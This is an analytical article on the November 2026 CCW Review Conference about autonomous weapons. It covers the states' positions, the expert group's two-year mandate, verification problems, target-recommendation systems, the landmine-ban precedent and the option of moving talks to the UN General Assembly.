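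The text still requires "control" as well as human judgment. That is a success for the treaty's supporters, because in March the US delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. But governments interpret "control" differently. Italy said that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly", according to the transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey said the term does not mean constant, direct control at every stage. A commander who sets a drone's search area and then loses contact with it could claim to meet both descriptions.

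### The Review Conference in November 2026

At a Review Conference that began on 16 November, the CCW's members had to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted five more years of expert work on non-binding rules (Edwards 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

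| Proposal | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days of talks in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | A non-binding instrument |
| What the conference adopted | 2027 and 2028 | An instrument whose legal force is undecided |

Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. At the same meeting, the United States praised the September text but said much legal and technical work remained. China said it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, a position vague enough to fit almost any of the proposals.

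European governments took different positions. Austria said another round of deliberation would solve nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding treaty but was willing to combine it with political commitments. France was open to negotiations but would accept a different mandate if consensus required it. Britain stressed preserving the existing agreement and did not call for a treaty.

Ukraine abstained in 2024 when the UN General Assembly voted to hold separate consultations on autonomous weapons. It has reason to be cautious, since a strict requirement that operators always be able to stop a weapon could prohibit many of its drones.

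The conference overran into Saturday 21 November. It then gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument, and the group will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

This mandate goes slightly further than the two more years of talks that some news reports described, because UN bodies often use "elaborate" to mean "draft". The General Assembly used the word that way in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote a convention on cybercrime, although that committee's mandate specified a convention and this one does not. The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that people could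 see the glass as half full or half empty, the Associated Press reported.

### How many countries want a treaty?

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. The majority is impressive, but a country could vote for an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

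Fewer states support a binding treaty. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters, though Jurist describes that figure as including states that were only open to negotiating one. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that wanted to begin negotiations, 70 of which belonged to the CCW. Those 70 make up 55% of the CCW's members, enough to win a vote but far short of consensus.

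### Would a treaty bind armed groups?

The December draft could legally bind armed groups, because it applies to civil wars as well as wars between states and says that the laws of war impose duties on all parties to a conflict and on individuals. That would help a court convict a captured commander, but it would do little to change the behaviour of a group like Boko Haram, which already ignores those laws.

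A treaty could do more by limiting supply, since armed groups would have fewer weapons to steal or buy if governments stopped producing certain kinds. General Christopher Musa, Nigeria's defence minister, said in September that the technology was becoming more accessible and called for shared rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). He added that states need assurance that restraint won't undermine their security.

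On 3 September, the chair removed the provision on making and transferring weapons. Armenia regretted that the revised text did not deal with transfers or with weapons ending up in the wrong hands. The deleted paragraph covered only weapons that can't be used lawfully, so it would not have covered a drone that an army uses legally but a group could misuse. It also would not have controlled the cameras, small computers and open image-recognition models that a group could use to build its own weapons.

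### Can inspectors tell two identical drones apart?

Suppose two drones have the same body, camera, computer and warhead, and both run software that finds vehicles in the camera's picture. One waits for a pilot to confirm the target, and the other attacks at once. The difference could be a single setting, which an inspector can't see from outside.

A missing antenna, as in Zaporizhzhia, suggests that a drone is autonomous but doesn't prove it. A drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable may also have no antenna, and a drone with an antenna could still select its own targets.

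Inspectors could check a large arsenal by sampling its drones. If 1% of an army's drones had forbidden software, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300), even in an arsenal of millions. Sampling works only if inspectors can read the software and trust that it will stay the same. An army could install permitted software before the inspection and replace it afterwards. Governments would also resist showing inspectors their code, partly because an enemy could use it to deceive their weapons. In September, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

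The chair's definition depends on what a weapon can do, so it would cover a drone with an unused autonomous mode. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove that anyone had switched the mode on, but they would still have to find it. The definition might also cover many drones that people pilot today, which would make it less useful for identifying the dangerous ones.

Treaties can work without inspectors. Countries have largely kept to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspections, although armies also had little need for these weapons. The December draft relied on states to investigate their own incidents. A stronger treaty could also require weapons to record how they selected targets, as the US Senate committee's draft would.

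### Software that recommends targets

A treaty based on this definition would not cover Lavender or Maven, because people approve the targets those systems propose. The December draft includes measures for states to reduce automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. It would not cover an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name from a list, or the staff who approved the strike on the school in Minab.

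This is a serious gap, because those strikes killed far more people than any drone known to have selected its own target. It may also encourage armed forces to avoid the rules by adding an approval button for appearances and saying that their weapons are no longer autonomous. To prevent this, a treaty would have to specify what a person must know and how much time they need before approving a target or launching a weapon.

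The CCW covers conventional weapons, so a protocol would not control AI-designed nerve agents either. The final text also drops references to design and development, so it lost most of its influence over the stage when engineers decide how much control a user will have.

### The record of the landmine ban

Supporters of a treaty often point to the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed on restrictions that many governments considered too weak. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention, and they finished it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

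The mine ban nonetheless changed what armies did. Countries that joined it have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines almost disappeared. The United States hardly used any after 1991. Stigma may explain some of this restraint, but the American military also had other weapons that did much the same job.

The war in Ukraine has shown that this restraint is fragile. Russia has laid mines across large areas. The United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving the treaty banning them because they feared a Russian attack. Armed groups in several countries still make their own mines. Dozens of other groups have signed pledges not to use them, so stigma can influence groups that want international recognition.

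Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than landmines, which anyone can recognise and which go on killing civilians for decades after a war. An autonomous drone looks like any other drone, and jamming gives armies more reason every year to want one. The landmine ban suggests that a treaty could slow the spread of autonomous weapons in peacetime and discourage their sale, but that countries might abandon the treaty when they felt most threatened.

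### Does existing law suffice?

The United States and Russia argue that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. In its working paper of 4 November, the US government added that it could adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. Ukrainian pilots' experience with terminal guidance supports the claim about civilians.

They are also right that the draft mostly repeats existing law, which already bans indiscriminate weapons, autonomous or not. But the draft repeats existing law partly because American and Russian negotiators resisted provisions that went further. The ICRC's proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objects by nature, would both have been new.

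Most governments at the conference thought that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. For example, existing law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions but doesn't specify how long a drone may search for targets without supervision, so two competent military lawyers could approve very different limits. Under the December draft, states should limit how long, where and against what a weapon operates, but the draft doesn't set figures either.

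The case for voluntary rules is weaker than it was a year ago. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain in early 2026. A government that prefers voluntary rules to a treaty should be willing to accept some voluntary rules. The paper also quotes Horowitz's warning that negotiators may lose touch with what armies are doing. His concern is reasonable, because a treaty that ignored jamming would be unlikely to survive a war.

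### Moving the talks to New York

If the expert group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, a single country can still block it. Supporters could instead take the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly has already held separate consultations on autonomous weapons. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by in den Bosch, informed delegates there about the Geneva talks.

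Two earlier treaties show what might happen if negotiations moved to the UN General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. The Assembly adopted it by a large majority within days, and China, which had abstained, joined in 2020. The Assembly also launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

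Russia calls discussion outside the CCW counterproductive. South Africa, which wants treaty negotiations, also warned against leaving the CCW, because splitting the talks could deepen divisions between states. The five countries that voted against negotiations in October include Russia, Israel and the United States, whose forces carried out most of the AI-assisted strikes in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran that have raised concern. A treaty without them would not directly restrain those forces, but it could bind countries that buy or manufacture drones and give the public a standard for judging countries that don't join.

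A weak agreement that includes the major powers is worth having only if it changes what they do, and the September text includes little that they don't already claim to do. If the 2028 text is no stronger, a vote in the Assembly would be better, even if the major powers didn't join at first.

The talks have failed to strengthen human control over strikes, because any member can hold out for a weaker text, and they have done even less about control over access to weapons. They have not, however, caused anyone to lose control of a weapon. The drafts and transcripts are strong evidence of which limits disappeared from the text. It is much less certain that those limits would have changed how armies fight, as the landmine ban suggests.
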